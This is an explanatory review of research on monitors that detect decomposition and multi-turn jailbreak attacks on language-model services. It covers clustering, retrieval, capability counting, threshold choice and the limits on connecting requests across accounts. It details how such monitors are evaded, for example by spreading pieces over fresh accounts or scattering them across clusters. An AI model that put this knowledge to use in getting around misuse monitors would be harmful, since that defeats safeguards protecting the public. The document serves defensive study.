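R is the current request's danger rating, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), and H is a penalty for suspicious signs in earlier turns. The penalty counts in full when R is 1, by half when R is 3, and not at all when R is 5, because an openly dangerous request can be flagged without the history. The score rises further if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns. In tests on two small models, the system detected over 70% of attacks only at the second turn or later, so a check on the opening message would have missed them.

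*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the answering model to do the monitoring. Before each reply, the model sets out the strongest innocent and hostile readings of the conversation, then answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. This training cut the average success rate across seven kinds of attack from 74.9% to 14.5%. Both studies used multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the conversation eventually reaches a forbidden request or answer. A decomposition attack may never produce anything so obvious, so both methods would probably work less well against one.

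### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A user's history may include hundreds of requests over many sessions, too many for a monitor to reread each time. Brown and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose which requests to keep.

Brown and colleagues first tested how well a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, could tell harmful from harmless examples by looking at single prompts. The harmful examples were subquestions written to answer the biology questions that frontier models refuse. The harmless ones were subquestions for WMDP questions, which the same models answer. The researchers repeated the test with jailbreak prompts.

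| Guard model | AUC, jailbreak prompts | AUC, subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On subtasks, the released model did only slightly better than chance. Training helped, but the examples came from the same attacking model as the test prompts, an advantage a real defender would rarely have. The test was also hard because the labels depended on which question a subtask came from, and two subtasks can be almost identical even if one came from a refused question and the other from a permitted one.

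Brown and colleagues' *buffer* keeps a user's most suspicious requests, whatever their age. The simplest kind of memory keeps the most recent requests instead, so on a busy account it soon loses the older ones. The trained guard model scores each request on its own, and the buffer holds the highest-scoring ones, up to 30. When a new request arrives, a second model, the judge, reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the service denies that user's later requests. The judge runs only once per request, however long the history.

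Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard 3 8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The smaller model had been trained to judge single prompts and was better at it, but it gained little from seeing a user's prompts together. The larger model could apparently work out what a group of requests might be for.

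This seems to conflict with the success of the 2-billion-parameter model in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, but that model is newer and read an agent's whole task in order. Brown and colleagues' judge compared a selection of biology questions with other biology questions, where harmful and harmless users differ much more subtly.

The buffer also depends on the scores it uses to choose which requests to keep. If a user has sent 400 requests, the buffer drops at least 370 of them. The judge will never read those, and they may include a vital subtask that looks ordinary on its own. Ordinary traffic from the same account also dilutes the signal and raises the false positive rate.

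### When to stop the conversation

Flagging an attack correctly does little good if the attacker already has the last answer they need. Ma and colleagues designed their system to evaluate an answer only after the user has received it, so any concern affects only the next turn. They argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, but in a decomposition attack, one reply does supply the last missing information.

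Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, try to identify that piece. They define the *closure turn* as the first turn at which the model's answer would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Suppose the wheeled robot were forbidden and a user already had answers about torque and batteries. If the user lacked only an answer about sensor calibration, the turn with that answer would be the closure turn. The monitor checks the draft answer before the user sees it because the request alone may not be enough, since a model can volunteer a crucial detail in reply to a vague question.

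To train and test such a monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They paired each attack with a harmless conversation that had a similar topic and technical language. Their monitor, TurnGate, is a model with 4 billion parameters. Training rewarded it for stopping an attack exactly at the closure turn and penalized it for missing an attack, stopping one too early or interrupting a harmless conversation.

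| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks stopped at the closure turn | Attacks stopped earlier | Attacks missed or stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Llama 3 8B) | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 89.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 83.1% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate, Qwen3-4B | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

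TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks in time, far more than a sequential monitor built on the same small model, but it also interrupted one harmless conversation in six. The sequential monitor with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, stopped fewer attacks than TurnGate and interrupted more harmless conversations. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that defence is "surprisingly easy". The most likely reason for the difference is that Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resemble the attacks, whereas the harmless agent tasks in DecomposedHarm are ordinary multi-step jobs.

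The average scores that Shen and colleagues report imply that TurnGate's early stops came about 46% of the way to the closure turn. By then, the user may have asked only questions that an interested student would ask. One of these scores gives an early stop partial credit equal to the turn at which the monitor stops divided by the closure turn, so stopping at turn 2 when the attack closes at turn 4 earns half credit.

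Live attackers, who could change their approach after a blocked turn, were harder to stop than recorded ones. TurnGate reduced the live attackers' success by up to 45%, with the largest reduction in the illegal goods category.

The closure turn also depends on what the user knows from outside the conversation, which the monitor can't observe. The people or models who label the conversations know the harmful goal and assume that the user has only what the conversation provides. A real attacker may already know half the plan or have answers from another model, in which case the answer that completes the plan comes before the labeled closure turn.

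*SafeDream* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, treats early warnings as a benefit rather than a mistake. It measures "detection lead", the number of turns between a warning and the point where the jailbreak succeeds. A monitor that flagged the first message would score best on that measure alone. Whether early flags should count as mistakes depends on what a flag triggers. An early flag that prompts closer watching barely affects the user, but one that ends the session can cut off honest work.

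### How current monitors compare

In an October 2026 benchmark, Pramod and colleagues compare 17 monitor set-ups on agents' conversations. For split tasks, they built the conversations from DecomposedHarm and marked a *harm window* in each. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. The median window is 10 messages long.

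The table shows results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%. The last two columns each use the threshold that gives the best result for that column.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | Attacks first flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
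| The whole conversation, for harm in the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model call selects from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages, with Chen and colleagues' simplest instructions | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

Memory improved detection on all nine models that ran both versions of the monitor. The version that judged intent from the whole conversation had a higher AUC than the one that read only the current message. But the version without memory still flagged 78% of attacks, which suggests that many of these conversations contain openly suspicious steps. The model that wrote the agent's messages could see the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked for the relevant step. DecompBench's subtasks are much better disguised, and guard models let about 97% of them through.

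Timing was poor throughout, and the table's figures are too favorable because Pramod and colleagues picked the thresholds using the same conversations on which they measured the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the first flag fell inside the window in only 4% of attacks for the monitor that judged intent, 21% for the one that judged actions from the whole conversation, and 33% for the memoryless monitor. Monitors with more history to read caught more attacks but tended to flag them before the agent had done anything harmful.

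Most of these early flags had a real basis. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 and found that 18 concerned preparation for the attack, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no harmful content before it. A provider might be glad to stop an attack during preparation, but that is also when an attacker's work looks most like other users' work. A monitor that relies on signs of preparation therefore needs testing against honest users who do similar things.

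The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The monitor that judged intent flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models with a usable threshold. It usually rated the refusal itself at 8 or more out of 10, because an agent that explains its concern seems to confirm the user's bad intent. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because no harm followed, but a provider looking for accounts to investigate might want some of them.

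A monitor that judges the agent's actions can also detect attacks in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, such as an e-mail it opens. On the benchmark's attacks of this kind, the monitor that judged actions reached an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged intent was close to chance (0.52). A service could therefore use the same monitor for both threats.

One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and the tools' outputs, and the attacks are recorded, so the attackers can't adapt to a monitor. Pramod and colleagues therefore say that good results on the benchmark aren't evidence that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary.

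### Choosing a threshold

Because misuse is rare, a false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 conversations were attacks, a monitor with that rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and even one with a 2% rate would raise about 200.

Most of the main monitors in the benchmark could not keep the share of harmless conversations they flagged to 2%. Pramod and colleagues tried three of them on both kinds of attack with Gemma, and in five of the six cases no threshold met that limit. The monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, so if more than 2% of harmless conversations get a 10, even the strictest threshold flags too many. With four of the nine sets of instructions from Chen and colleagues, Gemma could not meet even a 10% limit, because it gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 could meet the 10% limit only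 at the strictest threshold, where it caught 55% of attacks.

A provider can also choose the monitor's threshold based on the share of attacks it is willing to miss. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for multi-turn jailbreaks, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The provider collects n recorded attacks and marks the last turn at which it could safely have stopped each one. To stop a share γ of future attacks in time, it picks the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of the recorded attacks in time. With 99 recordings and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop at least 90 of them. The chance of stopping a new attack in time is then at least 90%, regardless of how good the monitor's scores are.

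The guarantee holds only if new attacks come from the same source as the recorded ones, as they would if a company hired its testers at random from one pool and the next attacker came from that pool too. Real attackers don't come from the testers' pool, and they may change their methods once a monitor is in place. The guarantee also places no limit on false positives, which depend on how well the monitor separates attackers from honest users. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service could meet any target by ending every conversation before it starts. The method could apply to decomposition attacks if the provider marked the turn before the closing answer, but the provider would need a reliable way to identify that answer.

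All these monitors need the relevant history. Brown and colleagues (2026) found that standard monitors caught essentially all attacks that stayed within one context, at a false positive rate of 5% per session, but did poorly when the work was spread over many accounts. Sun and colleagues observe that earlier successes with stateful monitoring also came from tests where the monitor could read all the history the attacker drew on.

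## Can a monitor connect pieces sent from different accounts?

A monitor can sometimes connect pieces sent from different accounts if they resemble one another in a way it can measure. The amount of other traffic makes this difficult. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, and seven of them belong to one attack. The monitor has no advance information about whether there is an attack, how many pieces it has or which accounts sent them. Comparing every request with every other would take about 50 trillion comparisons, and the monitor has to make each decision before the model answers.

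### Clustering conversations as they arrive

The online monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids most of these comparisons by sorting conversations into clusters. Each new request goes through four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar content get nearby positions.
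3. The system compares this position with the centre of each existing cluster. If one is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations.
4. A language model reviews the evidence only if the new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious conversations from other sessions. It then allows or refuses the request.

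A cluster of conversations triggers a review when its k highest scores add up to more than a set limit and each exceeds a minimum. Suppose k is 3, the limit is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3. Three conversations that each score 0.45 add up to 1.35 and trigger a review, although each looks only mildly suspicious alone. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.3 but don't trigger one, because two are below the minimum. The reviewing model has instructions to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

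If a million earlier conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, the monitor can compare a new request with each cluster instead of each conversation, which takes 5,000 comparisons rather than a million. Only about 1% of requests waited for a review, so the extra delay was negligible for the rest.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on an attack that used disguised pieces of hard security puzzles. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the puzzles alone, but solved about 37% of them by giving the pieces to GPT-5.2 agents in separate contexts. They hid the agents' conversations among recorded sessions of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At 100 to 1, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but read one conversation at a time.

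| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Clustering also reduced the number of harmful steps before the first flag by about 30%. Brown and colleagues count a missed attack as running to its end, so part of this improvement comes from attacks that the standard monitor never flagged.

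The monitor performed worse as harmless traffic grew. When it caught about 85% of attacks, it wrongly flagged roughly 3% of harmless conversations with 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and 4.3% with 100 for each, or about 1,170 of 27,200. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage over the standard monitor also narrows when harmless traffic becomes very large. A commercial service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

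When Brown and colleagues first compared types of attack in the same paper, the standard monitor caught only about 20% of the distributed ones, but it caught at least 55% in the simulated traffic. That left clustering less room to improve detection, so its advantage is smaller than the 20% figure suggests.

Six people with full access to the monitor's internals then spent two months attacking it, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that one attack could scatter over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it consults several related clusters for each request and removes duplicate evidence. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who switched accounts tended to reuse variants of the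 same prompt. Brown and colleagues still accept that an attacker who works hard enough can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Matching requests by purpose

Clustering by content works only if the pieces have content in common. Agents that attack one system often handle the same files and programs, so their conversations resemble one another. Separate questions may have no such overlap. In the robotics project, the user's question about batteries is more similar to strangers' questions about cordless drills than to the user's own question about sensor calibration. A search for requests similar to the battery question would therefore return the drill questions and miss the one about sensors.

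Liao and colleagues trained an embedding model to match requests by purpose. They started with MiniLM, a standard model with only 22 million parameters, and trained it on pairs of questions from the same split task. Training moved the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushed them away from those of questions from other tasks. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the nearest earlier requests from a bank. A guard model then reads the new request together with the retrieved ones and judges what task they could serve.

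The researchers tested the retriever on reworded questions from tasks outside its training data. Its ten nearest results included 65% of a task's other pieces on average, compared with 53% for the original MiniLM and 59% for a standard model more than 25 times as large. The guard model Qwen3-8B recognised 52% of the questions that came from harmful tasks when it was given one retrieved request, and 74% when it was given five.

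Better retrieval alone would not raise that figure much. When Liao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B five other pieces known to come from the same task, it still missed 23% of the harmful questions. The remaining failures come mostly from the guard model, which can fail to identify the purpose of the pieces even when it has the right ones.

Liao and colleagues also hid the split tasks among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For about 96% of the pieces, the nearest request came from the same task. That figure fell to 77% when they added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each piece, so look-alikes were a much bigger problem than the volume of traffic. In the hardest version of the test, none of the five retrievers exceeded 62% for pieces of harmful tasks.

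The WildChat test measured only retrieval, so it gives no false positive rate. A retriever always returns something, even for a request that isn't part of any plan. Liao and colleagues warn that a guard model might then combine strangers' unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful task.

*TwinGate* describes a system that also matches by purpose and is designed for a service that has no reliable information about who sent a request. The system encodes each request with two models. It uses the first, a standard embedding model, to check whether the service has already judged a nearly identical request. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from looking like a coordinated campaign. If the request is new, the second model places it on a map where pieces of the same harmful plan should be close together. The system blocks the request if any earlier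 one is close enough, even if the service allowed that earlier request.

Training pulls the pieces of one harmful plan together and pushes them away from harmless requests, but it does not pull harmless requests together. When the developers tried doing so, performance collapsed, because ordinary questions on one subject formed tight groups that looked like attacks. They also added each complete harmful goal to the training data, to give its dissimilar pieces a common point to move towards.

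The developers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including about 8,700 harmful plans, and used separate plans for training and testing. The system blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of the test plans and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at the third piece or slightly earlier, so the attacker typically already had one or two answers. Requiring two or three similar earlier requests before blocking delayed the first block further and lowered the share of plans caught to 73% and 51%, respectively.

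Blocking one piece may not end an attack, because the attacker can try again. In a separate test, the developers used an automated attacker that kept retrying. Its success rate was 99% without the defence and 9% with it, rising to 18% when the attacker had a copy of the system's model. Retrying worked against the attacker because the system stored each failed attempt in its memory, which made later pieces easier to recognise.

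With four graphics processors, the system handled more than 1,700 requests per second and kept the delay under 300 milliseconds for 99% of them. Memory limited the system more than speed did. One processor could hold six million past requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. Merging similar entries kept the system effective with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so one processor would cover nearly seven hours. Larger databases could reach further back, but a service would need enough storage to cover the expected length of an attack.

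### Counting what a user has gathered

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how similar the requests are. Experts first break each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which of these capabilities they provide. It does not read the user's requests, because a user can easily invent an innocent purpose.

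A user's marks accumulate and never expire. If building the wheeled robot were forbidden and required three capabilities, an answer about torque would give the user one of the three, and an answer about batteries would give them a second. Asking about torque again, or chatting about unrelated topics for a month, would not change the count. The system flags a user who has gathered a chosen fraction of the capabilities needed for any one attack.

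This design doesn't connect accounts, because it groups sessions by user ID and assumes that the attacker has only one. It could in principle keep the same record for each payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to get in large numbers than accounts. Isak and Dressman leave that to future work.

The experiments covered only two harmful objectives, a phishing kit for stealing passwords and an improvised firebomb. In 1,080 runs with nine models, the attacker obtained at least half of the required parts 18.7% of the time with a single request, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with separate sessions. However, splitting made little difference against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

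On 336 test scenarios, half of them attacks, checking each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages, similar to the one Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed in 2025, caught 72.0%, and the capability record caught 75.0%, a difference of about five attacks. Memory across sessions clearly helped, but these results give little evidence that the form of the memory mattered. The record was more robust, though, when the researchers filled a user's history with 25 copies of one session, which cut the buffer's recall to 43% and left the record's at 66%.

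Both objectives in the test were on the experts' list, so the results apply only to plans that experts had already broken down.

### How realistic the tests are

| System | What it stores | What it assumes about identity | Harmless traffic in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Cluster centres and each cluster's most suspicious conversations | Attackers can open any number of accounts | Recorded coding and web tasks, 10 or 100 per harmful conversation |
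| Liao and colleagues | A searchable bank of past requests | Sessions have no known connection | Harmless split tasks, and 50,000 WildChat queries for retrieval only |
| *TwinGate* | Two vectors and a decision for each request | No usable identity information | Public instruction datasets, filtered and without duplicates |
| Isak and Dressman | A list of capabilities for each user | Each attacker has one user ID | WildChat conversations and failed attack attempts |

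None of these tests used a provider's own traffic, and most of the harmless requests were easier to tell from attacks than real users' harmless requests would be. Brown and colleagues treated security puzzles as forbidden and mixed them mainly with ordinary software work. A monitor that only recognised security work would have done well on that test, but it would also flag professionals who look for weaknesses to fix them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the reviewing model's instructions that their policy can block legitimate defensive work.

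*TwinGate* excluded every harmless request that a guard model flagged as unsafe, so its test had few of the suspicious-looking questions that honest people ask. At 1,700 requests per second, even the test's low false positive rate of 0.2% would mean blocking three or four harmless requests every second.

The tests also don't show whether a monitor can tell one attacker's requests from similar requests by several honest people. If the robot were forbidden, one person's question about torque and another's about batteries could sit close together on a map organised by purpose, and the second person would get a refusal. Bowen Sun, the first author of the April paper on *TwinGate*, led a study in August that tested this problem directly. The study covered ten policies, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, and every policy either failed to stop attacks or blocked too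 many harmless requests.

### What companies do in production

AI companies connect accounts, and their most detailed reports concern distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The variety of accounts made it harder to recognise the campaign as one operation, but Anthropic traced it through request metadata, the records that accompany each request's text. Another network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic has since built classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting" to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

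Research on distillation confirms that pooling queries from different accounts can help. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a monitor that analysed queries from all accounts together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none. But the pooled monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, not distillation, so a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks the same as someone distilling it.

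Decomposition attacks give a monitor far fewer requests to analyze than distillation campaigns do. A distillation campaign leaves a statistical trace because it needs a huge number of answers, while the split tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark need at most thirteen requests. Success against distillation is therefore weak evidence that a service could detect a split task.

Companies also describe more general monitoring across requests. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and widened what its monitors read for high-risk users. OpenAI describes Astra's cross-conversation "safety context" as a way to recognise a user's state of mind or intentions in cases involving self-harm and violence. These measures could catch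 a task split across requests from one account, but OpenAI doesn't report how well they work when the task is spread over several accounts.

Anthropic says its classifiers can detect some misuse, such as espionage and data extortion, only by examining many requests together. This was one reason for its June 2026 rule requiring 30-day data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the rule less than three months later, after business customers objected. Anthropic plans instead to have companies that don't allow retention keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. Both companies have to protect customers' privacy while keeping some record of earlier requests,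 because a monitor needs that record to connect them to later ones.

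## What can a service achieve when it cannot see who combines the answers?

A service that cannot see who combines the answers can still stop decomposition attacks, but mostly by refusing honest users who ask for the same pieces. Sun and colleagues base their argument on two situations that leave identical records. In the robotics example, the first situation has three strangers asking about motor torque, batteries and sensor calibration from three accounts, and they don't share the answers. In the second, one person owns all three accounts and uses the answers to build a robot. The wording, the accounts and the order of the requests are the same, so any monitor makes the same decisions both times. If it allows all three requests, a robot gets built only in the second situation.

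Sun and colleagues prove that deeper analysis, such as inspecting draft answers or training the monitor on the traffic, can't distinguish the two situations because it starts from the same requests in both. Even refusing every request, which would prevent the robot, would not reveal which situation the service was in.

Account records can also mislead in the opposite direction, when several parties use one account. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that analysed all the requests sent with that key together could have mixed the criminals' requests with the company's own.

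### The price of stopping one attempt

Sun and colleagues then ask how well the best possible monitor could do. This monitor has the complete history of requests, knows exactly which piece each request provides, and has unlimited computing power. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers. Its limits therefore also apply to any weaker monitor with the same records.

Suppose building the robot is forbidden, and that 10 honest users ask about sensor calibration, 40 about torque and 100 about batteries. The attacker needs all three answers, so the service only has to withhold one, and withholding sensor calibration affects the fewest honest users. The service receives eleven requests about calibration and can't tell which is the attacker's. To block the attacker half the time, it has to refuse every such request half the time, which turns away five honest users on average.

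The same reasoning extends to many tasks at once:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of matched benign requests that the service expects to block. D is the number it would have to block to disrupt every task by blocking the least requested piece of each. The formula gives the lowest limit on the attacker's success rate that the service can guarantee for every task. It assumes that the attacker tries each piece once, that no two tasks share a piece, and that nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched ones.

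In Sun and colleagues' simplest case, 91 tasks need 365 pieces, and one honest user asks for each piece. Disrupting every task means blocking one piece of each, so D is 91. To halve the attack success rate, the service has to block an average of 45.5 of the 365 honest requests, or about 12.5%. To stop every attack, it has to block 91, or 24.9%. If it blocked only 1% of honest requests, attacks would still succeed 96% of the time.

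The service reaches this limit by concentrating its refusals. It picks one piece of each task, then makes a single random choice to block either every request for those pieces or none of them. For a task with five equally popular pieces, a service that blocks requests at random must refuse about 37% of honest requests to cut attack success to 10%. If it instead refuses one piece with 90% probability and allows the other four, it refuses only 18% on average. The service makes one choice for all tasks because, with a separate random choice for each of 91 tasks, at least one task would almost certainly get through.

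In Sun and colleagues' full data, each piece has 10 to 53 matched benign requests. If the service refuses the least requested piece of each task, full protection blocks 17.5% of the 11,393 benign requests instead of 24.9%. A provider that only wants to disrupt as many tasks as possible can start with those that have a rarely requested piece. This stops a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2% of the benign requests, and half of them by refusing 5.8%. The remaining tasks then have no protection, so this suits a provider only if the tasks it leaves alone are the less dangerous ones.

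### When honest users are recognisable

The service refuses far fewer honest requests if they come from accounts it already knows. Suppose an engineering firm asks about sensor calibration every week from the same account, and the attacker uses a new one. The service can block the first calibration question from any unfamiliar account and allow later ones from accounts it has seen before. It then refuses the firm only once, however many questions the firm asks.

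In Sun and colleagues' data, this rule ends one-attempt attacks while refusing 0.80% of matched benign requests, if all the honest requests for a piece come from one stable account. That is one refusal for each of the 91 tasks, out of 11,393 requests. If the requests keep the same wording but every honest user arrives through a new account, the rule blocks all of those users, and the refusal rate for benign requests returns to 17.5%.

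Real traffic presumably lies in between. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random ways of dividing the honest requests among accounts and let the rule refuse 1% of the honest requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and in nine out of ten arrangements the rate fell between 36% and 91%. A service for businesses with long-standing accounts might do fairly well, but a free chatbot with many first-time visitors probably would not. Most of this advantage disappears if attackers can try again after a refusal.

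### Ten policies on the same traffic

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They set the thresholds on one group of tasks, aiming to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of everyday traffic. Without changing the thresholds, they then ran a main test on 21 other tasks and a further test on 23 tasks from families not used to develop the defences. The table shows results with one attempt per piece.

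| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched benign requests refused | Attack success, new families | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model (Granite Guardian) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Monitor with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Monitor with descriptions of the forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
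| Counter that matches requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Counter with perfect recognition, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The adapted versions of *TwinGate* and of the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues blocked nothing in either test, nor did a monitor that kept a written record of what each request provides. No policy within both limits brought attack success below 97.6%. The monitor with a running summary stopped nearly all attacks on the new families, but only by refusing almost two thirds of the honest requests for the same pieces.

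Badly placed thresholds explain some of this. When Sun and colleagues chose thresholds with hindsight, using the new families themselves, the best practical policy still left attack success at 96.3% if it could refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests. Raising that limit to 10% lowered attack success to 60.3%, and stopping every attack required refusing 65.4% of the benign requests.

The monitors did better when few honest people wanted the pieces. A further test on the new families used only one matched benign request for each attack request. Within the limits, the monitor with a running summary cut attack success to 40%, and the one with a written record cut it to 65%. With more than eleven matched benign requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits left attack success above 99%.

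But these versions of the monitors were weak. Four of them relied on the same small language model, with 2 billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Half of the matched benign requests were longer than 6,300 characters. In all but three of the 2,491 matched requests in the main test, the actual question came after the first 400 characters, which contained only invented background. The adapted *TwinGate* read even less of each request. Even after Sun and colleagues repaired it, it blocked nothing, because almost every request closely resembled an earlier one and its scores no longer distinguished between them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a provider's best monitor would perform. The formula is stronger evidence because it applies to a defender with none of these faults.

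### Recognising a piece without knowing whose it is

Five of the eight scores behind the monitors separated requests for the needed pieces from everyday traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. This comparison was fairly easy, because the pieces are long programming specifications and the everyday traffic is mostly ordinary chat. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle was not identifying what a request would provide.

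The same scores did not separate the original attack requests from matched benign ones. Their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.54, close to chance. Five of the eight initially had AUCs above 0.97 because every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters and no attack request did. These high AUCs disappeared once Sun and colleagues deleted the shared opening and the background text after it.

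The near-chance result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the benign requests are variations on the attack requests, and the policy tests also rotated the attacker's role among them. So the experiment shows what happens when an attacker's request looks like an honest one, but not how often the two look alike on a real service. Sun and colleagues reply that an attacker can use any wording that an honest user might, although a careless attacker may not bother.

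The counter with perfect recognition always identifies which piece a request provides and blocks any request that would complete a set, so its results depend only on whose answers it adds together. When it added up pieces across all accounts, it stopped the attacks but refused 22.3% of matched benign requests in the main test, because strangers' questions kept completing sets that nobody was assembling. When it kept a separate count for each account, it refused no honest user but stopped no attack by someone who used a new account for each piece. If the service could see who actually received each answer, the counter would stop every attack without refusing any honest user.

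A service that counts requests across all accounts together refuses more benign requests when it has to decide in real time. It must refuse whichever request would complete a set of pieces, even if many honest people want that piece, because it can't predict which requests will come later. On one set of 2,167 matched benign requests, this method refused 22.4%, while a planner who knew all the requests in advance could have given the same protection by refusing 17.1%.

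Whether such a counter refuses too many harmless requests depends on how the provider measures refusals. In one of Sun and colleagues' traffic mixes, matched benign requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so a counter that refused a quarter of them would refuse about one in 6,500 harmless requests overall. Sun and colleagues warn that this overall rate can hide a serious burden, because the refusals all fall on the people who need those pieces. A provider might still accept that burden to guard against a potential catastrophe, but it would also need near-perfect recognition of the pieces, which none of the practical policies had.

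### Invented tasks, constructed traffic and cheap accounts

The attacks in the experiment are synthetic programming tasks that ran only in an isolated test environment. Sun and colleagues could therefore check automatically whether the pieces worked together, but it is unclear how well the figures apply to biology or fraud. The researchers also kept only tasks that could be split successfully. They screened 491 and dropped 229 because a piece or the final assembly didn't work, even with no monitor interfering. An attack success rate of 100% therefore covers only tasks that an undefended service had already helped to complete.

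The honest traffic is less realistic than the tasks. Language models wrote the matched benign requests, and the number of requests for each piece depends on how many variations passed the researchers' tests, not how many people want that piece. The 17.5% figure for full protection is therefore not an estimate for any real service. If a harmful project needs something that almost no honest user asks for, D is small and full protection has little effect on honest users. Public data can't show how common such projects are, because they don't record who combines answers outside the service.

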